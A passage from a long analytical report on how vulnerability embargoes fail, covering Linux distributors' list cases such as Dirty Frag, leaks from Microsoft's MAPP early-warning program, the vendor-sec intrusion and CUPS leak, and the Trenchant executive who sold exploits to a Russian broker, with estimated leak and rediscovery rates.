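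SiCk's exploit used only one of the two flaws, but Kim's release, which the distributors had agreed to, disclosed both before the kernel had a fix for the second. The next day, the stable-kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced a tracking number and a fix for the first flaw (Greg KH, 2026, *Dirty Frag*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes the major distributors hurrying to issue patches. Administrators could protect their machines in the meantime by disabling three kernel modules, but this also switched off IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and AFS, a shared file system.

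The agreement to publish everything may have made matters worse, since the second flaw was still obscure when Kim released it. But attackers who had seen the first flaw had good reason to look for others nearby, and administrators could not disable the right modules until they knew about the second flaw.

Dirty Frag counts as an early ending but not as a leak from the lists, because the fix that revealed the flaw was public two days before the lists received the report. It also wasn't an independent rediscovery, because SiCk worked from that fix, which existed only because someone else had found and reported the flaw. SiCk's attack was an n-day exploit, meaning one built after a fix is already public.

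Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository, and tells people reporting such flaws to go straight to oss-security. It allows exceptions for recent kernel fixes and minor curl flaws, on the assumption that few people will recognise what the change is for. That assumption used to be reliable. At least 19 of the 135 reports embargoed in 2024 and 2025 had appeared elsewhere in some form before they reached the lists, one of them more than two years earlier, and none of those embargoes ended early.

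### The other five

A week after Dirty Frag, nearly the same thing happened again. The security company Qualys had reported a flaw in the Linux kernel's check on whether one running program may use ptrace to inspect another. The kernel's developers published a fix on 14 May. As Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) recounts, Spengler then posted a short analysis of it, and SiCk published two exploits. When Qualys contacted the distributors' list, members told it to post publicly instead, because the exploits were already out.

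Unlike Kim, Qualys held back its full advisory to give people time to patch. It released the advisory on 20 May, as first planned, after another researcher had published a thorough account of the flaw. Two of the five early endings in 2026 involved the same kernel rule, the same commentator and the same exploit writer within eight days. They are closer to one event than to two independent ones, so the interval around 3.6% is too narrow.

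Only one embargo ended early in 2025, when the person who had reported the flaw published the details. A feature of systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux machines, let programs inside a container reach a login service outside it, although a container is supposed to be isolated from the rest of the machine. Dahlman (2025), in *Systemd vsock sshd*, posted the details to the public list in December under a sentence saying that they were "to be publicly released on January 6". Another subscriber asked whether Dahlman knew that the list was public. Dahlman did, and blamed the confusion on bad wording and a learning curve. January 6 was the date for a wider campaign to warn users. In January, Dahlman confirmed that the only embargoed part had been on the public list for a while.

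The uutils flaw affected a rewrite of the basic commands that every Linux system needs. Funk (2026) published it in *uutils coreutils 'stdbuf' uses LD_PRELOAD on a world-writable temporary file* a day after it reached the private list and six days ahead of schedule. Openwall's row gives the reason as "the issue is already disclosed publicly" and links to a comment in the uutils project's public bug tracker. This suggests that someone working on the software disclosed the flaw, but the discloser isn't named in the row.

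For the last two cases, the table quotes the decision to end the embargo but gives no reason. A report warning of compromised certificates from eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, had a 14-day embargo, but within a day someone told members to treat it as over. The flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, came out "one day earlier than planned". The wording in both cases is consistent with a leak, but no more so than with a fix that was ready early or a disclosure elsewhere.

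There were no known leaks by list members in these 34 months. By the rule of three, zero leaks in 274 reports gives an upper 95% limit of 1.1% per report, or about one leak per 710 embargo-days. If the three unclear cases were all leaks by members, the rate would be 1.1%, with an interval from 0.2% to 3.2%. Openwall's tables count reports, not subscribers, so they can't be used to calculate a rate per participant.

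Those limits apply only to leaks that somebody noticed. An embargo would not end early if a member secretly passed a report to an attacker, or if an intruder read the mail undetected, as one could on vendor-sec, the lists' predecessor. The tables also leave out leaks from other disclosure systems, such as the one that exposed flaws in the CUPS printing software in September 2024. The tables are good evidence that distributors rarely leak in ways that force an early release, but weaker evidence that distributors rarely leak at all.

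### When someone else finds the same flaw

An embargo can also fail because an outsider finds the flaw independently. A shorter embargo reduces the risk of both leaks and rediscovery. Halving the list of people told in advance should make a leak less likely, but it doesn't affect the chance that an outsider finds the flaw.

Jann Horn and Qualys each found the ptrace flaw. Horn proposed a patch in October 2020, but the kernel's developers did not adopt it, and the flaw remained unfixed for more than five years. Qualys learned of Horn's patch only when someone mentioned it in the discussion of Spengler's analysis.

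Two 2017 studies produced very different estimates of how often outsiders find a flaw that someone else is keeping secret. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained data on more than 200 exploits from a private group that had developed or collected them. They checked when other people publicly reported the underlying flaws. After a year, outsiders had found about 5.7% of them. An exploit and its underlying flaw survived for 6.9 years on average.

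In the Harvard paper *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws from the public records of software projects, mostly web browsers and the Android phone system. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when separate people reported it. Between 15% and 20% of the flaws were rediscovered within a year. For Android alone, 13.9% were rediscovered within 60 days.

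Much of the gap comes from differences in the flaws studied. Exploit developers prefer flaws that they expect to last, so a private stockpile contains many that are hard to find. Browser and phone makers pay rewards for reports, so many researchers search the same code at once with similar tools. The counting methods also widen the gap. The RAND study could count only rediscoveries that became public, so it would miss a second exploit developer who also kept the flaw secret. A project's bug tracker records a duplicate report even if neither finder discloses the flaw publicly.

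The choice between the RAND and Android rates matters a great deal for a short embargo. If rediscoveries are spread evenly over time, the RAND rate predicts 0.2 during the 1,200 embargo-days of 2026, and the Android rate predicts three. The record contains no confirmed case of an outsider ending an embargo through unaided rediscovery, although any of the three unclear cases could be one. That is compatible with both rates. Even at the Android rate, there would be no rediscoveries about 5% of the time, and a rediscovery may not end an embargo if the finder tells the developers privately or tells nobody.

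Neither rate accounts for researchers' tendency to look for flaws like those recently publicized. Copy Fail drew attention to one part of the kernel in late April 2026, and related flaws followed within weeks. Someone else is much more likely to find a flaw that resembles a recently publicized one than an average flaw of the same difficulty.

### Whether AI has changed the odds

Both 2017 studies describe people searching by hand or with much simpler tools. Language models can now read large amounts of code cheaply, and many people giving similar models the same code may find the same mistakes. At the end of April 2026, before Dirty Frag, the engineer Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

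The best evidence that duplicate discovery is more common than the 2017 figures imply comes from Kroah-Hartman, who sees most kernel fixes. He finds different groups reporting the same problem within the few days it takes to adopt a fix, iTnews reports. At the 2017 Android rate, only about 1.7% of flaws would have a second finder within a week, so regular duplicates within days suggest a higher rate, at least for the kernel. But Kroah-Hartman gave no number of duplicates and no total, so his observation doesn't provide a new rate to replace the 2017 figures.

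The lists also received more reports, about 14 a month in 2026 compared with fewer than seven a month in 2025, and single reports now cover more flaws. The curl developers announced three flaws together in February 2025 and 24 together in October 2026. The developers of rsync, a program for copying files, announced 33 at once in August. Easier searching could explain these increases, as could a few well-funded teams working through neglected code, but the tables do not record how anyone found a flaw.

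Dirty Frag is weak evidence about AI's effect on embargoes, despite its place in the debate. SiCk told iTnews that no AI had helped to find the exploited flaw. Finding it meant reading a public change and recognising what it repaired, which some people have always been able to do. If language models can do this quickly for every change to the kernel, the exception that lets kernel flaws stay under embargo after a public fix will stop working, even if unaided rediscovery remains rare. No figures from 2026 separate early disclosures caused by reading public fixes from those caused by unaided rediscovery.

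### The case for and against embargoes

Critics of embargoes can point out that while distributors prepare, everyone else runs vulnerable software without knowing it, and an attacker who has found the flaw can use it freely. If someone else is likely to find the flaw, an embargo mainly keeps defenders uninformed. In the Dirty Frag case, distributors got less than four hours of private warning, hardly enough to build and test an update.

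Some finders have stopped giving notice. On 13 May a company published an exploit for Fragnesia, another flaw related to Dirty Frag, apparently without warning the kernel's developers or the distributors. Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, accepted that embargoes were rapidly becoming less useful but objected to releasing exploits this way to promote an AI service that finds flaws. The lists' terms don't bind such finders, who never accepted them.

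Dahlman, the reporter in the systemd case, defended embargoes against Stanley's argument. Stanley had also suggested that nobody should use a language model to write patches for a flaw under embargo. Dahlman replied that an embargo lasts 14 days at most, far less than it takes to train a new model, so a flaw typed into a model is unlikely to surface in another user's answers before the release. (A provider's staff or an intruder could still read the text.) Dahlman saw a larger problem in that AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to repair. Shortening or dropping embargoes does not help anyone repair software faster. Kroah-Hartman agreed.

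The two sides disagree mainly about how likely someone else is to find the flaw during the embargo. At the Android rate from 2017, the chance is 1.7% for a week-long embargo. If AI has made rediscovery ten times as fast, the chance is 16%, and the embargo is still clearly worthwhile for a serious flaw, because immediate publication would give the flaw to every attacker before a fix exists. If rediscovery is a hundred times as fast, the chance rises to 83%, and a week-long embargo becomes hard to defend. At that speed, the chance would be 39% even for a two-day embargo.

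The 2026 record fits the lower figures better. OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project that Stanley's foundation supports, kept using embargoes after he wrote. It brought 25 reports to the lists between 30 April and the end of October, and none became public more than a few minutes early. With a hundredfold increase, someone else would have found most of the same flaws. Some of these finders could have kept quiet, but probably not all.

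People who report kernel flaws still use embargoes, but shorter ones. The first three kernel reports of 2026 took 14, 20 and 50 days to become public. The 12 that reached the lists after the ptrace flaw took a median of five days, and none of their embargoes ended early. A shorter embargo gives anyone else who has secretly found the flaw less time to exploit it, but it would not have helped with Dirty Frag or the ptrace flaw, whose embargoes failed within four hours because the fixes were already public. To prevent that, kernel developers would have to hold back a fix until distributors are ready to ship it, or alert distributors before the fix appears.

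## Leaks from vetted partners and shared disclosure systems

Members of the Linux distributors' lists caused no known leak in 34 months. Microsoft's early-warning program for security companies has stricter membership conditions, requiring a signed contract and a review, but it has had one established leak and two suspected ones since 2008.

### What vetting and a secrecy agreement can do

Providers can vet partners only on what they can observe. Microsoft's published rules require companies joining the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to sell products that protect Microsoft's customers and not to make attack tools. Applicants must also show that they can keep data secure before release and disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. These conditions exclude companies with an obvious use for a secret flaw but reveal little about the individual analysts who will open the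 files.

A secrecy agreement works mainly by deterrence. A company that breaks it can lose its membership and its reputation, but only if Microsoft works out who was responsible. When 81 companies hold identical copies of a file, Microsoft can't tell from a copy on a public forum which company leaked it. Putting a slightly different mark in each copy would let Microsoft trace the leaked one to a single company. But a leaker can remove the mark by describing the flaw in new words, and the mark is useless if the leaked copy never surfaces.

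The agreement also binds only those who accept it, which excludes intruders. An employee can sell a report without the managers' knowledge. A government can order a company to hand one over, and an American contract gives the company little protection against its own country's law. Security Conversations makes similar points about MAPP, warning of rogue employees, planted staff and states that hack security companies. Contractors are another route, and outsiders reportedly used it to reach Claude Mythos Preview.

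### Who gets Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Anyone can then work backwards from the fix to the flaw, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag. Before MAPP, attackers and security companies started this work at the same time. MAPP gives security companies a head start, so that antivirus software and network filters can block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the fix.

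Unlike Linux distributors, MAPP members don't prepare the fixes, so Microsoft could issue them without telling members anything. Telling members gives customers better protection in the days or weeks before they update.

Microsoft started the program in October 2008, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Adobe Partner on Security Program* (2010). It had more than 45 members the next summer (eWeek, 2009) and 81 by April 2021 (Bloomberg, carried by TechCentral). The members are companies, and the number of people who read the reports is not public. The current rules divide members into four tiers.

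| Tier | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies with a legal or policy duty to disclose flaws to others |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | New members without such a duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited companies that test Microsoft's guidance |

Members receive technical details and occasionally proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is real by triggering it. They must report how useful the data was ten days after each release, and which flaws they built protections for after 30 days. Microsoft can suspend members that don't meet its requirements. These reports track whether members use the information, but not whether they keep it secret.

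### The 2012 leak

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft released MS12-020, a fix for a flaw (CVE-2012-0002) in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, code that used the flaw to crash unpatched machines was circulating publicly. In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) wrote on Microsoft's behalf that the code's details appeared to match what MAPP partners had received. Microsoft knew of no public code that could take control of a machine.

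Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who found the flaw, had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaw reports and passes them to software makers. ZDI quickly denied leaking it. The public code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, as SecurityWeek reported, so it must have passed through Microsoft.

In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies Co., Ltd. had breached its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the program. This announcement and Microsoft's March statement very likely concern the same leak, although neither statement names both the company and the flaw. Microsoft announced an investigation into leaked partner data in March and reported on it in May, and no other such leak was public at the time.

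Later press accounts make stronger claims, such as TechCentral's report that DPTech leaked evidence of the flaw to Chinese hackers. Microsoft did not disclose who received the material, whether anyone at DPTech passed it on deliberately, or whether it left the company before the fix came out. The public code appeared only after the fix, so Microsoft did not have to release the fix early, and an analyst who counted only early releases would have missed this leak.

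The case counts as admitted because the provider acknowledged it, and the markers in the code independently confirm it. Its severity is "copy is public". Microsoft said it had strengthened its controls starting with the May release but gave no details.

### Exchange in 2021

The next suspected leak involved far greater damage. Microsoft told MAPP's top tier about a critical flaw in Exchange, its email server software, around 18 February 2021, and released fixes on 2 March. Between those dates, attackers broke into a huge number of Exchange servers, many of them over the last weekend of February. TechCentral puts the total at more than 60,000 email systems. Microsoft blamed Hafnium, a group it describes as sponsored by the Chinese state.

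People familiar with Microsoft's inquiry told Bloomberg that it had focused on at least two Chinese companies in the program. Four members said they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity since the attack, in some cases without being asked. Microsoft declined to discuss possible leaks by participants. Everything known about the inquiry comes from anonymous sources, so the leak is still only suspected.

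A MAPP leak could not have started the attacks, because the security company Volexity traced the first ones to early January, more than six weeks before the notice of 18 February. Hafnium or someone else must have known about the flaws by then, through independent discovery or an earlier leak from elsewhere. A MAPP leak could still explain why a quiet campaign became a mass one in late February. Alternatively, the original attackers may have learned or guessed that a fix was close and decided to break into as many servers as possible before it arrived.

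By April 2021, at least 13 Chinese companies had taken part in MAPP, and Microsoft had removed two of them. Only DPTech's removal followed a leak. According to TechCentral's sources, Microsoft removed Qihoo 360 in 2020 after the United States placed export controls on it. A year earlier, Microsoft had named Qihoo 360 among the program's top contributors.

### SharePoint in 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, and many customers run it on their own servers. In May 2025 Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel, broke into it at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and won $100,000. The contest's organiser, ZDI, now part of the security company Trend Micro, reports the flaws that contestants use to the software's maker so that it can fix them.

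| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Khoa demonstrates the attack |
| 24 June | First notice to MAPP members |
| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice; first known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases its first fixes |
| 19 July | Microsoft publicly addresses active attacks |

Dustin Childs, ZDI's head of threat awareness, gave Reuters the notice dates, which appear in Babu's *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*. Microsoft (2025) dated attempted attacks to as early as 7 July and attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. Check Point, a security company, saw the first attempts the same day, against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*. Attackers eventually breached more than 400 agencies and companies,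 including the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

Childs thought someone in MAPP had most likely used the notices to build the exploits. The attackers were ready before the fix existed, so they could not have developed them by studying it. He added that, since many of the attempts came from China, it was reasonable to suspect a company in that region.

If there was a leak, it more probably came from the members that Microsoft trusted most, because they were notified earlier. In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, Childs says the first notice went out 14 days before the release. The other two went out five days before, which matches the ANS tier, and one day before, which matches the standard 24-hour notice. A member told on 7 July would have had only hours to pass on the details, and the attackers only hours to use them. That is possible if the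 notice included working code, but the earlier recipients had far more time. The Chinese members' tiers in July 2025 are not public.

#### How much the timing proves

The attacks began after the first notice, as expected if there was a leak, but the timing could also be chance. About 53 days passed between the contest and the fix. If attackers working alone had been equally likely to start on any of those days, they would have had about a one-in-four chance of starting on or after 24 June. The timing is therefore up to four times as likely with a leak as without one. Someone who put the chance of a leak at 20% before seeing the dates should raise it to about 50% at most.

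Even that slightly overstates the case for a leak. Attackers who began looking after the contest would have needed several weeks to find the flaws and build an exploit, so they were more likely to be ready in July than in May. The more striking match, with the notice of 7 July, could also have another explanation. That was the day before Patch Tuesday, and anyone holding a secret SharePoint exploit would have had reason to use it before a scheduled release that might make it useless.

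Childs also argued to The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*, that the attackers had an exploit that got past the fixes released the next day, which suggested to him that they had inside knowledge. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, according to Microsoft, the attempts on 7 July targeted the two original flaws, CVE-2025-49706 and CVE-2025-49704. The versions that bypassed the fixes received separate numbers later in the month, and by then anyone could have studied the fixes and found what they missed.

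#### The rival explanation

Satnam Narang, an engineer at the security company Tenable, told The Register that the attackers may have worked out the exploit themselves. The researcher Soroush Dalili had reproduced it with help from Google's Gemini model, and Narang suggested the attackers could have used a similar model. They also had a clue from the contest, because everyone in the field knew somebody had broken into SharePoint.

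Dalili's work shows that a skilled person with an AI model could rebuild the attack, but it doesn't show that the attackers did so by 7 July. On that date they had neither the fix nor the screenshot and technical details that researchers published afterwards. The base rate of rediscovery gives Narang's explanation more support. At the rate measured for Android flaws in 2017, an outsider has about a 12% chance of finding a given flaw within 53 days. The chance is lower for the SharePoint attack because it needed two flaws, although the contest improved the odds by showing people where to look.

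The details could also have leaked from outside MAPP, since Khoa, ZDI and Microsoft's own staff all had them before any member did. Childs works for ZDI, so he was well placed to know the notice dates, but ZDI was also a possible source of the leak.

Microsoft gave MAPP members no guidance on the two later flaws. Childs said he would stop telling a channel anything if he thought it had leaked, but he also said Microsoft might have been too busy to notify anyone. On the public evidence, a leak from MAPP is about as likely as not, so the case counts as suspected.

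### What Microsoft changed

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. A spokesperson, David Cuddy, said these members would instead get a more general written description when the fixes came out (Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, 2025). The rules Microsoft published in 2026 are slightly looser and give these members general information six hours before release.

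Cuddy did not comment on the SharePoint investigation's findings beyond saying that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Microsoft does not appear to have published a finding by late 2026. The restriction is therefore not an admission of a leak, since Microsoft might have made the change even if it had found none, given the legal risk and the political pressure after the attacks.

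The legal risk comes from a Chinese rule, in effect since September 2021, that requires anyone who identifies a flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Microsoft blamed the rule for a rise in the number of unpatched flaws used by Chinese state hackers, according to Risky Biz News (2022). The rule may not cover a company that learns of a flaw from Microsoft, since the company arguably hasn't "identified" it, but a member in China may not want to argue that with its own government. Reporting the flaw to the ministry before the release would be a leak under the definition used here, even if the law required it.

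With the new six-hour notice, a member could wait until Microsoft had published the fix and still meet the rule's 48-hour deadline. The old 24-hour notice would also have allowed this, but notices of five or 14 days would not. The rule can't explain the leak of 2012 or the suspicions over Exchange, because both came before it took effect. A restriction based on written law also doesn't address informal ties, and a former MAPP member told Bloomberg that many companies in the program, in various countries, presumably had at least informal ties to their own security services.

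Microsoft did not expel the Chinese companies. In November 2026, its partner page still listed companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, welcomed the restriction because Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives. But he had also told The Wire China, for its article *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), that Microsoft should be able to protect its customers in China, which is harder if local security companies learn of flaws late. In the same article, the consultant Adam Kozy argued that Chinese membership gives the United States a better view of what China can do. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to keep the relationship, since it earned about 2% of its sales in China in 2020.

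Some critics would cut the program for everyone. Errata Security's *The MAPP zero-day protection scam* (2012) argued that members often write filters that recognise only Microsoft's sample code, and so miss the different exploits that attackers write later. If so, the code is of little use to defenders but very useful to attackers when it leaks. Security Conversations called on Microsoft to suspend the Validate and ANS tiers, whose members hold details for longest, and keep the entry level. Members told Bloomberg that the early data was critical, but none has published a comparison of attacks blocked with and without it, which would be needed to settle the argument.

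### An intruder and an unexplained copy

Two other disclosure systems leaked in ways that better vetting of members might not have prevented. One was vendor-sec, the predecessor of today's distributors' mailing lists. In early 2011 its administrator, Marcus Meissner, discovered that someone had broken into the server and had apparently been reading the list's mail. The break-in dated from 20 January or earlier. Meissner disabled the backdoor and told the subscribers in March. The intruder then returned and wrecked the server, and Meissner closed the list for good.

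The reports would have leaked even if every member had kept their promises. The intrusion exposed all the mail that passed through the server for at least a month. Nobody has published which flaws the intruder read about or shown what the intruder did with them. If the intruder had been a little more careful, they might have read the mailing list undetected for years.

The leak of a report on CUPS, the printing system on most Linux machines, is harder to explain. Simone Margaritelli, an Italian security researcher, found several flaws in CUPS. An attacker could use them to add a fake printer to a vulnerable machine over the network, then run commands on that machine when someone next printed to the fake printer. Margaritelli shared the report through VINCE, CERT/CC's online system where people who find flaws work with software makers to handle them. A copy of the report leaked, so Margaritelli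 published the details on 26 September 2024, ten days before the planned disclosure.

Margaritelli said the leaked copy was the exact file uploaded to VINCE, including the exploit, and had not been shared anywhere else. If that is right, the leak came from someone with access to the case, from an intruder at one of the participating organisations, or from VINCE itself. Margaritelli suggested a backdoor, an insider or a lack of vetting, but had no evidence to show which was right. Nobody appears to have publicly identified the leaker since.

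The report turned up outside the group, which confirms the leak, but how it got out is unknown. Three days earlier, Margaritelli had announced on social media that the disclosure of a severe flaw affecting Linux systems was coming. That post wasn't a leak, because it revealed only that a flaw existed, but it gave people a reason to look for the report and anyone who had it a reason to show it off.

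VINCE had no obvious equivalent of MAPP's markers. If each participant had downloaded a slightly different copy, the leaked file might have identified the account it came from, but it would not have shown whether the account's owner or a thief had used it.

### Leaks per year and leaks per flaw

MAPP had been running for about 18.2 years by early December 2026, which is long enough for a rough yearly rate.

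| Cases included | Leaks | Leaks per year | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or admitted (2012) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.31 |
| With suspected cases (2021 and 2025) | 3 | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.48 |

The program therefore leaks about once every 18 years on the strict count and once every six on the loose one. Those rates imply a 24% and a 56% chance, respectively, of at least one leak over five years. The suspected cases affect the estimate more than anything else, and Microsoft may be the only party with the evidence to resolve them. Both rates leave out leaks that nobody noticed, such as a member passing code to a spy agency.

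The rate per flaw is far lower because each year of the program covers many flaws. Microsoft released 92 security bulletins in the year to June 2013, according to its *Announcing the 2013 MSRC Progress Report featuring MAPP expansions* (2013). At that pace, it would release about 1,670 bulletins in 18.2 years. One leak would be 0.06% of that total, and three would be 0.18%. The rate per flaw would be lower still because a bulletin often covered several flaws, but Microsoft does not share every flaw with MAPP, which would raise the rate.

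The Linux distributors' clean record over 274 embargoed reports is too short to show that they keep secrets better than MAPP members do. Even at a leak rate of 0.18% per report, that many reports would produce only half a leak on average, with a 61% chance of none.

The risk of a leak for a particularly dangerous flaw is probably many times the average of 0.06% per bulletin. Most of Microsoft's flaws are of little use to an attacker, so nobody bothers to steal them. All three MAPP cases involved software that an attacker could reach over a network, and the Exchange and SharePoint flaws opened servers full of confidential documents and mail. The exact risk for such flaws is unknown because there is no public count of comparable ones that passed through the program safely.

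The flaws are not independent either, because a disloyal employee at a member company sees every notice the company receives and can choose the most valuable flaws to leak. If Microsoft doubled the number of flaws it shared by adding ones of little interest, the leak rate per flaw would halve, but that employee would be no less dangerous. The yearly rate is therefore a better measure of whether the group of recipients is trustworthy.

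It will take a long time to learn whether the 2025 restrictions worked. Even at the old rate of 0.16 a year, the program would have had a 79% chance of going from July 2025 to December 2026 without a new leak or suspected leak. By the rule of three, Microsoft would need about 18 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

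## Leaks from exploit makers and brokers

Microsoft's partners have to keep its early warnings secret for only days or weeks, but an exploit sold to a government can stay valuable for years. Anyone who gets a copy therefore has much longer to find a buyer, and some buyers advertise what they will pay.

### Who buys exploits, and for how much

Independent researchers and specialist companies both write exploits. One such company, Trenchant, is a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris and sells only to the US government and select allies. The Russian broker Operation Zero has operated since 2021, according to a US Treasury statement reported in Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). It openly advertises that the Russian government is among its customers. Spyware companies also buy exploits and build them into products for police and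 intelligence agencies.

Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* reports that Operation Zero offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits in September 2023. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in April 2024. In October 2025 Apple, which pays for reports of flaws in its phones so that it can fix them, raised its top reward to $2 million before bonuses. The highest offers are for complete sets of exploits that take over a phone without any action by its owner, and a single component earns far less.

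Buyers pay partly for exclusivity. Each use of an exploit may expose it, because the target may notice the attack or a security company may capture the code. If each customer's use had a 3% chance per month of exposing the exploit (an invented figure), the exploit would last 33 months on average with one customer and seven months with five. A government buyer also has reason to worry that another customer will use the same exploit against that government's officials. A seller who promises exclusivity gives up other sales, and so charges the one buyer more.

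The buyer can't check whether the seller has kept a promise not to sell the exploit to anyone else, because selling a second copy doesn't change the first. Contracts therefore spread the payments over time. Peter Williams, a Trenchant executive, sold stolen tools to the broker Operation Zero under contracts that generally entitled him to one payment once the broker had confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In one contract, he also agreed to provide at least three months of support, such as updates, for $10,000 a month.

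These terms give a seller good reason to avoid publicity, because a fix can end the payments. They deter quiet resale much less. Williams's last contract was for $500,000, with $300,000 upfront and two later instalments of $100,000 each. Suppose the instalments depended on the exploit still working, and a second sale would raise the chance of losing both by 20 percentage points. The expected loss would be $40,000, so a dishonest seller would expect to profit from any second buyer who paid more than that.

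The seller's incentive to keep the exploit from spreading ends after the last payment, or once a fix makes the exploit useless against up-to-date devices. The code can still be sold because it works on devices that haven't been updated, but the seller no longer loses money if it spreads.

### Peter Williams

Williams had the kind of background that vetters look for. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, and by 2016 had joined one of the two companies that L3Harris later merged into Trenchant. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on the sentencing filings, reports that Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025.

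In April 2022 Williams contacted Operation Zero under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell it a Trenchant tool for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which blocks remote intruders but not an employee with a portable drive. Williams had "super user" access, so he could see all the tools on the network and the logs of who had used it. He copied tools from the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved them to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant.

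He signed a $2 million contract for a second tool in December 2023, a price in line with Operation Zero's advertised rates. In October 2024 Trenchant made him general manager. That month, the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code.

Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the investigator. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had used an isolated device to go online. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer, telling him on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm. The company later fired the developer, who learned from colleagues that it suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied this and said he had worked only on iPhone exploits. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's own actions. The court documents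 do not address whether Williams deliberately framed the developer.

Williams sold the eighth tool in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating. On 2 July, days after sending the code, he told agents that the most likely culprit was someone with access who had copied files onto a phone or an external drive. On 6 August they showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed to copying files that way. The Justice Department's charging document (2025) gives 6 August as the end of the period for its second count.

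He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets and admitted taking at least eight exploit components over three years. Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. Neither Trenchant nor L3Harris was accused of wrongdoing in the case, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

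Williams could have earned up to $4 million under the contracts, and he received about $1.3 million. The Justice Department put his employer's loss at $35 million, and he accepted that figure in his plea. The figure seems to have come from Williams himself, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. The company's own evidence is sealed. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris in addition to an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zero Day. None of these sums measures the harm to anyone whose devices the tools were used against.

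If the $35 million figure is roughly right, Williams received less than 4% of what the theft cost his employer. A company could therefore badly misjudge an employee's temptation to steal its tools if it looks at their value to the company, because the employee cares about the price a buyer will pay.

Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones, and that Williams had picked those he thought "least likely to create harm". Outsiders can't check the second claim, because prosecutors have publicly identified the tools only as Items 1 to 8.

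This case is a confirmed leak in which an outsider holds a copy. It counts as one leak, but would count as eight if the rate were calculated per exploit.

On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) also covers a company that Zelenyuk set up in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The sanctions were the first use of a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). They block property and banking under US jurisdiction but can't recover the code.

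### Where the stolen tools went

The Treasury said Operation Zero, the Russian broker, had resold stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not name. Williams admitted recognising code he had written and sold to Operation Zero in use by a broker in South Korea. He then sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

There is less public evidence of attacks. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said the exploits "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims". That is a prosecutor's inference, and the announcement identifies no victim or attack.

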